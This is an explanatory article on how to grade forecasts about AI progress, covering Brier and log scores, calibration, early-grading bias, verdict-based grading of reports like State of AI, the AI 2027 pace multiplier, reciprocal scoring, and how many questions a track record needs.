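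The forecasts should also date from the same time. A copy of OpenAI's risk questions on Metaculus at one point showed 85% for cybersecurity and 25% for CBRN. On those two questions, the Metaculus crowd's mean Brier score would be 0.293, better than the survey's 0.325. But the autonomy question had resolved Yes by then, so the Metaculus forecasters had information that the survey's respondents lacked. AI Futures Project dealt with a similar problem by also ranking two groups of its respondents separately: the 138 who answered before OpenAI announced o3 and the 275 who answered after.

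Metaculus' Peer score directly compares people who forecast the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between one person's log score and everyone else's, and higher is better. The Peer scores on a question add up to zero. When people have answered different questions, the grader has to adjust for difficulty. ForecastBench, a public test of AI forecasters, does this for the ranking that Epoch AI republishes. The adjustment is an estimate, so shared questions are better where possible.

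Ranking forecasters can tempt them to gamble, even when they all answer the same questions. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of coming first. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a contest held in 2023, when the next presidential election looked like a coin toss, with questions about American politics in 2025. A forecaster who answered every question as if one candidate were certain to win would fail completely half the time, but would probably beat every honest competitor the other half. Contests about AI have the same weakness if most of their questions depend on whether progress speeds up.

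### Calibration, discrimination and uncertainty

When a record is long enough to contain several forecasts at each probability, a grader can split the mean Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

To calculate them, the grader puts forecasts with the same stated probability into one group.

- Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts.
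- Discrimination is the squared gap between the share that happened in a group and the share that happened overall, averaged in the same way. Statisticians usually call this "resolution", but it has nothing to do with resolving a question.
- Uncertainty is s(1 − s), where s is the overall share that happened. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

Suppose three people forecast the same 20 events, and ten of them happen. Ann gives every event a 50% chance. Ben and Cleo pick the same ten events as likely, and eight of those happen, along with two of the other ten. Ben gives the likely events an 80% chance and the rest 20%. Cleo gives them 99% and 1%.

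| | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 | 0.036 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.196 |
| Log score | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help predict which events will happen. Cleo knows as much as Ben but is overconfident. She does better than Ann on the Brier score and much worse on the log score, so which of them ranks higher depends on the scoring rule. Cleo could match Ben just by making her probabilities less extreme, while Ann would have to learn something about the events.

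Brier saw a similar pattern in 85 real forecasts of rain. When the forecasters gave at least an 80% chance of rain, it rained only half the time, and he suggested that they adjust their scale. He added that the usefulness of forecasts depends on how often they are close to 0% or 100%, as well as on good calibration.

We learn nothing about the three risk forecasts from the split. Every event happened, so uncertainty and discrimination are both zero, and the whole score of 0.2575 counts as calibration error. With only one forecast at each probability, we can't tell poor calibration from bad luck.

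### Deadlines and changing forecasts

Suppose a forecaster gives an event claim a 40% chance of coming true within a year, and six months pass without the event. If the forecaster believes the event was equally likely to occur at any time in that year, the forecast should now be lower, because only half the year remains.

The chance of getting through the whole year without the event is 60%. With a constant chance per unit of time, the chance of getting through each half must be the same number, and the two halves multiplied together must give 0.6. So each half has a √0.6 = 77.5% chance of passing without the event, and the forecast for the remaining six months is 22.5%. In general, if a fraction t of the period has passed without the event, the new forecast is

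p(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1 − t)

After nine months the forecast should be about 12%. The probability of a persistence claim rises instead, from 60% at the start to 77.5% halfway through. The formula also helps compare forecasts with different deadlines. A forecaster who says 40% for one year should say 22.5% for six months and 64% for two years.

The assumption of a constant chance is often wrong for AI. If a company has announced a new model for November, an uneventful summer is little reason to lower the forecast. If progress is speeding up, most of the probability falls near the deadline. The formula is still useful for checking a forecaster who gives 40% in January and again in December without explaining why.

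When people can change their forecasts, the grader has to decide which ones count. Metaculus averages the score over the time a question is open. In one of its examples, a question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster makes no forecast on the first day, then says 40%, raises it to 70%, keeps it there for a day, and ends at 80%. The daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average +27. Averaging over time rewards people for being right early and updating quickly.

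If an event claim comes true early, averaging only over the days before it happened would make the score improper. Suppose the event can happen only at the end of June or the end of December, with a 22.5% chance each time if it hasn't happened already. The honest forecast is 40% from January to June and 22.5% after that. The January forecast makes up the whole score if the event happens in June, but only half otherwise. Early successes therefore count double, and a forecaster would get the best expected score by saying 51% in January instead of 40%.

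Metaculus prevents this by continuing the average until the scheduled closing date and scoring every day after an early resolution as 0. A correct forecast on a question that resolves in the first week therefore gets almost no points, which can disappoint forecasters. But 0 is neutral only on a scale like the Baseline score. On the Brier scale, 0 is perfect, so the grader should first subtract the baseline's score.

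### The cost of grading early

Grading a whole list before its deadline also favours event claims over persistence claims. Cotra, for example, named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026, such as organising a child's birthday party, and five that it probably wouldn't, such as organising a wedding with 100 guests. She was about 80% confident in each forecast.

In this invented example, suppose the forecaster gets four of each five forecasts right, just as she expects, and every event that happens does so before the grader checks.

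| | Five event claims | Five persistence claims |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the deadline | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Mean Brier score at the deadline | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Already settled when graded early | 4, all correct | 1, wrong |
| Mean Brier score when graded early | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The two halves of the list are equally good, but an early grader would conclude that Cotra is very good at predicting what AI will do and very bad at predicting what it won't do.

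The survey on OpenAI's risk ratings shows the same effect with real results. By 8 May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues could report that two questions had resolved Yes. o3-mini had become the first model to reach medium risk on autonomy, as OpenAI's *o3 mini system card* records, and the company's Deep Research tool had reached medium on cybersecurity. No question could resolve No before the end of December. The final mean Brier score was 0.2575, but scoring only the settled questions in May gives 0.141, which looks like real skill.

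Researchers who test AI forecasters on old questions run into this problem as well. Paleka and colleagues compare it to meeting a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether anyone will find alien life before 2040. If the traveller already knows the answer, it must be yes, because a no couldn't be confirmed until 2040. A dataset from Halawi and colleagues, limited to questions that had resolved by January 2024, included questions like "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" A model could work out the answers in this way for at least 3.8% of the questions in that dataset and at least 10% of those in another from Tao and colleagues.

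Their remedy is to use only questions whose answer the grader could have confirmed by now, whatever it turned out to be. For a list of predictions, that means selecting by deadline. A grader in December 2026 can score every prediction due by the end of November, including those that came true long before. Predictions due in 2027 have to wait, even if some have already come true.

The best way to get an interim grade is to ask for interim forecasts at the start, such as one probability for June and another for December. A grader who has only the December figure can convert it to an earlier date with the constant-chance formula. For 8 May, the survey's forecasts of 60%, 30%, 40% and 65% become about 27%, 12%, 16% and 31%. Two of the four events had happened by then, but all four can now be scored, and the mean is 0.26 instead of 0.141. A 50% forecast converted the same way would have scored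 worse, at 0.33, partly because the first two events to happen were the ones respondents had considered most likely. This interim grade is fairer, but it relies on an assumption about timing that the respondents never made.

### Scoring the court-case example

The court-case prediction still needs a probability. Suppose that on 1 January 2027 the forecaster gives it 65% and the critic gives it 30%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) If somebody runs the same test in December 2026, the results can provide a "nothing changes" baseline. Suppose two of the three chatbots reached ten bad briefs in 1,000 that month. The baseline probability that the prediction will come true is then, say, 90%.

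| Brier score | Forecaster, 65% | Critic, 30% | Constant 50% | Nothing changes, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction comes true | 0.1225 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Prediction is false | 0.4225 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 |

If the prediction comes true, the forecaster scores better than the critic and the coin flip but worse than someone who assumed nothing would change. Many correct sceptical predictions about AI would also score worse than that assumption.

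The constant-chance formula doesn't apply to the rewritten prediction, which depends on a test in the last five days of December 2027. Nothing can settle it before then, so the critic has no reason to change the forecast unless new evidence appears. If a new version of ChatGPT does badly in an informal test at the end of June, the critic might raise the forecast from 30% to 60%. If the prediction then comes true, the critic's score is 0.49 for the first half of the year and 0.16 for the second, or about 0.33 on average.

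Forecasting has to stop before the official test starts on 27 December, because from that day anyone with a subscription could test the same models and get a good idea of the result. The forecaster could add this paragraph to the rules:

Each side states a probability on 1 January 2027 and may change it until the end of 26 December 2027. Probabilities below 1% count as 1%, and those above 99% count as 99%. The main result is the Brier score, averaged over the whole period. The judges also publish the log score, the scores of both sides' first forecasts, and the scores of constant forecasts of 50% and 90%. If the judges annul the question, nobody receives a score.

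## Scoring predictions that state no probability

The Brier and log scores require a probability, and most public predictions about AI don't state one. Graders usually assign verdicts instead, such as true, partly true and false. Verdicts are easy to understand, but combining them into a measure of skill requires choices that can greatly change the result.

### Hits, partials and misses

State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, has one of the longest public records of graded predictions that state no probability. Each edition since 2018 has ended with up to ten predictions for the next twelve months, which the authors grade a year later as hits, partials or misses. By the 2026 edition they had graded 69 predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The success rate is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit, and 67% if they count as hits.

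How partials are counted matters even more for the latest batch, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. The score is 20% if partials count as misses, 45% if each counts as half a hit, and 70% if they count as hits.

State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) defines a partial as a prediction that got the direction right but failed a specific condition, such as a threshold that was approached but not crossed. Its full list shows that the grade has covered other situations too.

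| Prediction | What the authors found | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A sovereign state invests over $10 billion in a large US AI lab, prompting a security review | Infrastructure partnerships, but no direct investment in a lab | Partial |
| Opposition to data centres sways some US elections in 2026 | It became a campaign issue, but voting was still to come | Partial |
| Deep learning continues to dominate the discussion | Yes, but "not entirely clear how to evaluate this" | Partial |
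| A small image model matches the best accuracy, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters | A model with about a fifth of the parameters reached 89.53% | Hit |

The image model fell short on both size and accuracy, so the prediction should be graded partial by the authors' own definition. They also note that the 2024 edition broadened a prediction about an AI company acquiring a chip company to "acquires or builds", and they count that prediction as a hit. Readers can spot these cases only because the authors publish a reason for every grade, which many forecasters don't do.

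State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* graded the data centre prediction as partial, explaining that the effect on November's election results was unknown at publication. The grade meant that the prediction was unresolved, not that it was half right. The elections have now taken place, so the authors could now replace the partial grade with a final verdict. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a scorecard for the essay of the same name, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It avoids confusing unresolved predictions with half-right ones by using separate verdicts for "open" and "too early". It also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict.

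Graders would give far fewer partial scores if they split bundled predictions into separate claims. For example, one prediction combined "data centre opposition becomes a campaign issue", which was a hit, with "it sways an election", which was still open.

### What a baseline forecaster would have said

A hit rate also counts easy and difficult predictions equally. The State of AI Report predicted that no self-driving company would drive more than 15 million miles in 2019. Waymo, the leader, drove 1.45 million, so the prediction would have been correct even if Waymo had driven ten times as far. In 2024 the report predicted that an open-source model would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, and DeepSeek-R1 did so within three months.

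A forecaster can therefore get a high hit rate by predicting only things that are nearly certain. The authors similarly argue that a coin flip is the wrong benchmark for them because most of their predictions concern unlikely events. Their 48% hit rate isn't necessarily a worse record than Marcus's sixteen out of seventeen.

To correct for difficulty, a grader can ask an independent person to give each prediction a probability before the outcome is known. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of hits to expect from the list without any special insight. In this invented example, the forecaster with the lower hit rate has the better record:

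| | Safe list | Bold list |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 10 | 10 |
| Baseline probability of each | 90% | 20% |
| Expected hits | 9 | 2 |
| Actual hits | 9 | 4 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% |
| Hits above baseline | 0 | 2 |

State of AI Report got 48% of its 69 predictions right, which could reflect considerable skill or none, depending on how likely the predictions seemed when they were made. If a sensible outsider would have given them an average probability of 30%, the report got about 12 more right than expected, but if the average would have been 60%, it got about eight fewer.

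Unstated probabilities are hard to reconstruct afterwards. When the 2025 list came out, *The Year AI Went Industrial* (2025), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that the list's predictions "mostly seem like matters of course". Its first example, that AI agents would make more than 5% of a major retailer's sales, was a miss, and only two of the ten predictions were full hits. A grader who saw the misses in late 2026 could easily have concluded that the list had been bold.

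When several people predict the same events, each person can be scored relative to the others, as in Metaculus' Peer score. GJ Open, a public forecasting site, ranks people by their accuracy relative to others in the same challenge, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for people choosing easy questions by subtracting the question's average from each Brier score and dividing by the standard deviation.

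The same correction works for verdicts. If nine out of ten people get a question right, the average is 0.9 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so a correct answer scores (1 − 0.9)/0.3 = 0.33 and the one wrong answer scores −3. If only two out of ten are right, a correct answer scores 2 and a wrong one scores −0.5.

If nobody else forecast the items on an old list, the baseline could come from a language model whose training data ends before the list was published, since that data can't include the outcomes. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a ranking of AI forecasters that uses a fixed model in a similar way, by setting GPT-4o's skill to zero.

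### Turning words into probabilities

Some forecasters express their confidence in words. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had helped produce the estimate, later asked his colleagues, who had all agreed on the phrase, what odds they had meant by it. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Official definitions don't fully solve the problem. "Likely" means at least 66% in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), but 55% to 80% in American intelligence reports. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked volunteers to interpret sentences from IPCC reports. "Very likely" officially means more than 90%, but readers typically gave it a probability well below that, even when they had the definitions in front of them. Printing the numbers next to the words brought their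 interpretations closer to the official meanings.

"High confidence" is harder to convert to a probability, because both the IPCC and American intelligence agencies use "confidence" to describe the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of an event. Someone can be highly confident that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In a list of AI predictions, "high confidence" probably means "very likely", but "low confidence" could mean 55% or 20%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.30 for a 55% forecast and 0.04 for a 20% forecast.

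A grader has to choose the conversion before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster makes ten "high confidence" predictions and nine come true (invented figures):

| "High confidence" means | Mean Brier score | Mean log score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.130 | 0.44 |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.098 | 0.47 |

Suppose 90% of a forecaster's predictions came true, and a grader assigns them a probability after seeing the results. A friendly grader will choose 90%, which guarantees that the forecaster looks perfectly calibrated. A hostile grader can choose 99% and call the forecaster overconfident, or 70% and call the forecaster underconfident.

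The best solution is to ask the forecaster for a probability while the question is still open. If it's too late for that, the grader can convert the wording to probabilities in several ways, publish the scores under each, and see whether the conclusion changes. The grader can also check, without any conversion, whether "high confidence" predictions came true more often than "medium confidence" ones. This check only works if every prediction is phrased as something the forecaster expects to happen.

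### Predicted quantities and dates

A forecast of a quantity often comes with a range. In October, Todd (2026) checked his own numerical forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. One was that, by the end of 2026, AI would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person six hours, with a range of about five to nine hours. He counted three outcomes inside his ranges and two misses, both of which predicted much slower progress than occurred. In one of the misses, he had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath test by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

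Two of the three successes, on task length and revenue, were also predictions for the end of 2026, so Todd was counting them early. A predicted range for a rising quantity, like a persistence claim, can be proved wrong before the deadline but can't be proved right until then.

Counting how many ranges contain the answer has other weaknesses. A range from one minute to one year would almost always succeed, and a near miss counts the same as a wild one. The interval score deals with both. For a range that the forecaster is 80% sure about,

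Interval score = width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome falls outside it

Lower scores are better. The 10 is 2 divided by the 20% chance of a miss, so a 90% range would use 20. If Todd's five to nine hours was an 80% range, an outcome of seven hours would score 4 and an outcome of 12 hours would score 4 + 10 × 3 = 34. A wider range of three to 15 hours would score 12 in both cases.

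A threshold ladder provides more detail by turning one quantity into several yes-or-no questions. The court-case example currently has a single threshold of ten bad briefs per 1,000, so it treats 11 and 90 in the same way. Suppose the forecaster also gives probabilities for higher thresholds, and ChatGPT produces 20 bad briefs. (All numbers are invented, and to keep the arithmetic simple, the only possible results are 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40.)

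| ChatGPT produces at least | Forecast | Happened? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bad briefs | 70% | Yes | 0.09 |
| 20 bad briefs | 40% | Yes | 0.36 |
| 30 bad briefs | 20% | No | 0.04 |
| 40 bad briefs | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The mean Brier score is 0.125. Multiplying each score by the gap between thresholds, 10, and adding the results gives 0.9 + 3.6 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 5. This is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which in general is

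CRPS = ∫ (P(t) − o(t))² dt

P(t) is the stated probability that the result is at least t, and o(t) is 1 if the result is at least t and 0 otherwise. The integral adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold t.

The CRPS has the same units as the forecast, so the forecaster's score is 5 bad briefs. For someone who gives a single number with no uncertainty, the CRPS is the distance between that number and the truth. A critic who says "exactly 10" therefore scores 10, twice as bad as the forecaster, although the forecaster's median is also 10. Because CRPS results have units, a grader shouldn't average them with ordinary Brier scores. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which tests AI forecasters, keeps multiple-choice and numerical questions on separate tracks.

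Scoring the logarithm is usually better for quantities that grow by multiples, such as revenue or task length. A forecast of six hours is wrong by a factor of two whether the answer is three hours or 12, but in plain hours the second error is twice as large. The grader has to announce the scale in advance, because the choice of scale can change which forecaster scores best.

Dates work the same way, with questions such as "by the end of 2027" and "by the end of 2028" as the steps of the ladder. In 2018, the State of AI Report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China within a year. The report marked the prediction a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report accepts that forecasts with a one-year deadline should be marked down for being early. That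 seems right, but a verdict marks down a forecast that is three years early as much as one that never comes true, and a ladder of dates would distinguish between them.

### The pace of AI 2027

The scenario in *AI 2027* contains many quantities and dates but doesn't attach a probability to each. In February 2026, AI Futures Project graded the scenario's 2025 predictions by asking how fast the world was moving relative to it. It expressed the answer as a multiplier, where 1 means exactly as fast and 0.5 means half as fast.

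For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. The scenario predicted that valuations would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI's didn't until October. The increase took about six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion.

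The headline result was that progress on the quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Other ways of combining the same predictions gave higher figures:

| Method | Pace |
|---|---|
| Averaging within categories first | 58% to 66% |
| Mean of individual predictions | 75% |
| Median of individual predictions | 84% |

Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power, where growth was mostly on pace. The authors preferred to average by category so that computing power wouldn't count for nearly half of the result. They argue that the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing makes AI, and that one can track capabilities directly. This is a good reason, but it would be more convincing if they had published the weights along with the scenario.

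The grade for one item also depended on which version of the scenario's prediction was used, because the published graph of coding time horizons contained an error. Progress was running at 0.66 times the pace shown by the curve on that graph. It was running at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' April 2025 model, chosen from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. The fairer grade for a track record is 0.66, because readers saw the faulty curve and nobody should get credit for an unpublished forecast. The 1.04 figure is more useful for predicting what happens next, because a mistake in drawing the graph isn't evidence about AI.

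In July 2026 the authors added that, with more data, the pace looked more like 75%. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) then gave 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. Its authors had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been slow, so the new range isn't a straightforward improvement on 65%.

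Readers disagreed about what else to drop. The scenario's largest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, and AI Futures Project wondered whether a different survey would have measured it better. A commenter on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that he trusted the chosen survey more than the authors' impression that people were paying more attention. AI Futures Project also relayed a suggestion that public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so it belongs in a grade of the whole scenario but not in an estimate of when later milestones will arrive, a distinction that seems right to keep.

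The multiplier is useful for that kind of estimate. The scenario has AI automating coding at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 21/0.65 = 32 months, until the end of 2027. At 84%, it would take 25 months, until May 2027. So the choice of averaging method alone shifts the date by seven months. The authors expected slower growth in computing and staff to delay it further, to mid-2028.

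Such an estimate assumes that the scenario stays wrong by the same proportion. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used a METR report to estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was already speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the scenario. The METR figures behind the estimate are very uncertain, but in August the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Because that forecast states a probability, a grader who accepts the estimate can give it a log score, which would be at least 3.2.

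An average pace also hides errors that cancel out. Two predictions with paces of 0.5 and 1.5 average to a perfect 1, although both are badly wrong. A multiplier can also fall without any change in the world. The forecasters lowered their estimate of how much AI had been helping researchers in early 2025, so their estimate for the end of that year was close to their original estimate for its start.

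Some predictions can't be given a pace. The scenario has China consolidating its AI projects in mid-2026, which its authors count as a miss so far, but the consolidation may be late or may never happen. The prediction about extreme chatbot incidents is either true or false. The 65% figure also doesn't measure the forecasters' skill, because they didn't necessarily consider the scenario's dates their median estimates. Todd describes the scenario as a forecast of the most likely path, which can be earlier than the median.

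### Questions without an observable answer

A commenter on AI Futures Project's February post pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model "was aligned" until something goes wrong. Scoring rules also can't grade forecasts on many other important questions about AI, such as what would have happened under a different policy, because nobody observes the outcome.

One substitute is to score people against each other. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. More accurate predictions earn larger prizes. If everyone expects the other group to research the question carefully, the best way to predict its median is to do the same.

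Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with each other may all settle on a lazy answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people who win a prize only if they all give the same estimate of deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious work, and nobody would gain by being the only one to change their answer. But if they know that one of them always does the serious work, and that anyone else who did it would reach the same figure, they can win only by all answering 500 million.

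*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which 1,284 people worked on ten forecasting tasks whose answers could be checked, under either reciprocal scoring, a proper scoring rule, or no accuracy incentive. Forecasts under reciprocal scoring were slightly less accurate than those under the proper rule, but the difference wasn't significant, and both groups were more accurate than the control group. The review adds that the setup was closer to scoring people against a stand-in for the truth than to full reciprocal scoring. A second study applied the method to the effects of 13 government policies on COVID-19 deaths but couldn't test its accuracy.

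*Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) estimates Brier scores from other participants' answers, with a statistical correction for how often those answers are likely to be wrong. On over 100 geopolitical questions, its estimates were close to the true scores.

These methods work badly when the whole group makes the same mistake. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and in November Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. If the survey had used reciprocal scoring, a researcher who privately expected 2027 would have got a better score by saying 2054. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely, so that each side can expect the other to find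 the same evidence. Sharing information helps with missing facts but much less with a shared bias. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose such scores as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores, which seems the right role for them.

Forecasts of other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys over 300 experts, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by 2030 and predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each description at the end of that year. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute originally reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. After readers objected, it revised the report to state that the average expert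 expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid".

An expert's probability of rapid progress can differ considerably from the share of the panel they expect to choose "rapid". Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% if it doesn't (invented figures). The expected share is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%, almost three times the expert's own probability. Another expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 27% of the panel to misjudge it as rapid, would give the same answer.

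The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. Squared error, which LEAP uses, favours the expected share of 27%, while absolute error would favour the median of 20%. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread the question, and others probably misread it too.

The institute had a decent reason for its wording, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. One of its researchers replied that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that the criticism did not greatly affect the results. A survey could ask experts for their own probability of rapid progress and, separately, for the share of the panel they expect to choose it. The institute could then report the first answer as what experts believe and score the second in 2030.

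## How much a short track record can show

Suppose the forecaster gave the court-case prediction a 65% chance and the critic gave it 30% (invented numbers). If the prediction comes true, the forecaster gets the better score. Someone who had no idea beforehand whose probability was right should now favour the forecaster's by 65 to 30, which means about a 68% chance that it was the right one. If the prediction turns out false, they should favour the critic's by 70 to 35, or about 67%.

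These odds are the ratio of the two people's probabilities, and the natural logarithm of that ratio, here ln(65/30) = 0.77, is the difference between their log scores. Over several independent questions the differences add, so the ratios multiply. Four wins like this in a row would favour the forecaster by about 22 to 1. But people rarely win four times in a row against a sensible opponent, so in practice distinguishing the two takes a much longer record.

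### How many questions it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to every event on a list, and a critic thinks such events happen only 60% of the time. A grader wants a test that wrongly sides with the forecaster at most 5% of the time if the critic is right, and correctly sides with the forecaster 80% of the time if the forecaster is right. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The usual approximation for the number of independent questions is

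n = ((1.645 × √(0.6 × 0.4) + 0.842 × √(0.7 × 0.3)) / (0.7 − 0.6))² ≈ 142

(The values 1.645 and 0.842 cut off the top 5% and the top 20% of a standard bell curve.) Someone who publishes ten predictions a year would need 14 years. With only 20 questions, at least 17 of the events would have to happen for the grader to reject the critic's view, and the chance of that is only 11% even if the forecaster is right.

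Comparing two people's Brier scores can take longer still. Suppose their true averages differ by 0.02, and the difference on individual questions has a standard deviation of 0.2, which is typical of two people who disagree by about 20 percentage points on fairly uncertain events. Either of them could be the better forecaster, so the test is two-sided and 1.96 replaces 1.645:

n = ((1.96 + 0.842) × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 785

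A gap of 0.02 is worth detecting, since it is roughly the gap between a forecaster whose probabilities are typically 10 percentage points away from the true ones and one whose probabilities are typically 17 points away. Larger gaps take far fewer questions to detect, because the number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap. A gap of 0.04 takes about 196 questions, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 31.

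Luck can hide large differences in skill. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, calculates that a forecaster who is 10 points off still beats a perfect one 16% of the time over 100 questions, and 2% of the time over 400.

Winning a large contest is weaker evidence of skill than it seems. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated contests with 100 questions and 300 people, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to be around the 100th most accurate person, and the very best never won. The best forecasters gave nearly the same probabilities, so they got nearly the same score. The others differed more from one another, and a few happened to err in the right direction often enough to come first.

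Aldous points out that his model treats people's errors as independent, although real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to make the same mistakes. When he set even the best contestants' errors at 15 points, the better contestants did win more often. He also quotes research in which top performers stayed accurate across hundreds of questions over two consecutive years, which is much better evidence of skill than one win. AI Digest's 2025 survey had more people than his simulation but only about a tenth as many questions, so its exact ranking is weak evidence of who forecasts best.

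*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). Two equally good teams would end up at least that far apart about 94% of the time. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points, which was statistically significant. The bots have clearly improved since then, but the summer result can't establish which team is better now.

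Most published records of AI predictions are far shorter than 142 questions. The table gives 95% Wilson intervals for three of them, calculated as if every prediction were independent.

| Record | Correct | Interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AI Forecast Ledger, September 2026 | 1 of 5 | 4% to 62% |
| Marcus, "high confidence" predictions for 2025, by his own count | 16 of 17 | 73% to 99% |
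| State of AI Report, 2018 to 2025, full hits only | 33 of 69 | 36% to 59% |

The difference between Marcus's success rate and the State of AI Report's is too large to be luck, but the two lists weren't equally difficult.

### Questions that share a cause

The intervals in the table are too narrow because predictions about AI are not independent. If progress is faster than expected, AI will probably do better than expected at mathematics, programming and computer use. Epoch AI notes that scores on the benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite correlated, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying "capability" factor.

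Suppose a list has n predictions, and the correlation between any two results is r. The variance of the average result is then 1 + (n − 1)r times what it would be if the predictions were independent. The list therefore carries as much information as this number of independent predictions:

Effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 17 predictions with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 17/5.8, or about three. Nobody has measured the correlation for Marcus's list, but he mostly predicted that some limit would persist through 2025, so one big breakthrough could have made many of his predictions wrong together. If the correlation was 0.3, the interval for his success rate would run from roughly 40% to almost 100%.

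| Correlation | 17 predictions | 142 predictions | 785 predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 142 | 785 |
| 0.05 | 9.4 | 17.6 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between predictions is r, the effective sample size never exceeds 1/r, however long the list gets. Even with a correlation as small as 0.05, a million predictions would be worth less than 20 independent ones. So adding more questions about the same year and the same technology soon stops helping.

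A forecaster can make the scores on their predictions less correlated by including some that fast progress would make right and others that it would make wrong. Cotra's list does this well, with five things AI would probably be able to do by the end of 2026 and five that it probably wouldn't. A surprisingly fast year would help her score on the first five and hurt it on the other five. It also helps to compare forecasters who agree about the overall pace of progress, since their scores will differ for other reasons.

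Another remedy is to test forecasts over several separate periods. Paleka and colleagues add that the forecasts must be made at different times as well as resolve at different times. Suppose somebody predicts in January 2025 what AI will do by the end of 2025 and by the end of 2026. Both sets of predictions depend on whether the rapid progress of 2024 continued, so a lucky guess about that counts twice. A new set of forecasts made in January 2026 would be a better second test, because by then everyone knew how 2025 had gone.

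### Experts and superforecasters since 2022

The best-known comparison of AI experts with general forecasters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the contest mentioned earlier. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate and biology. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

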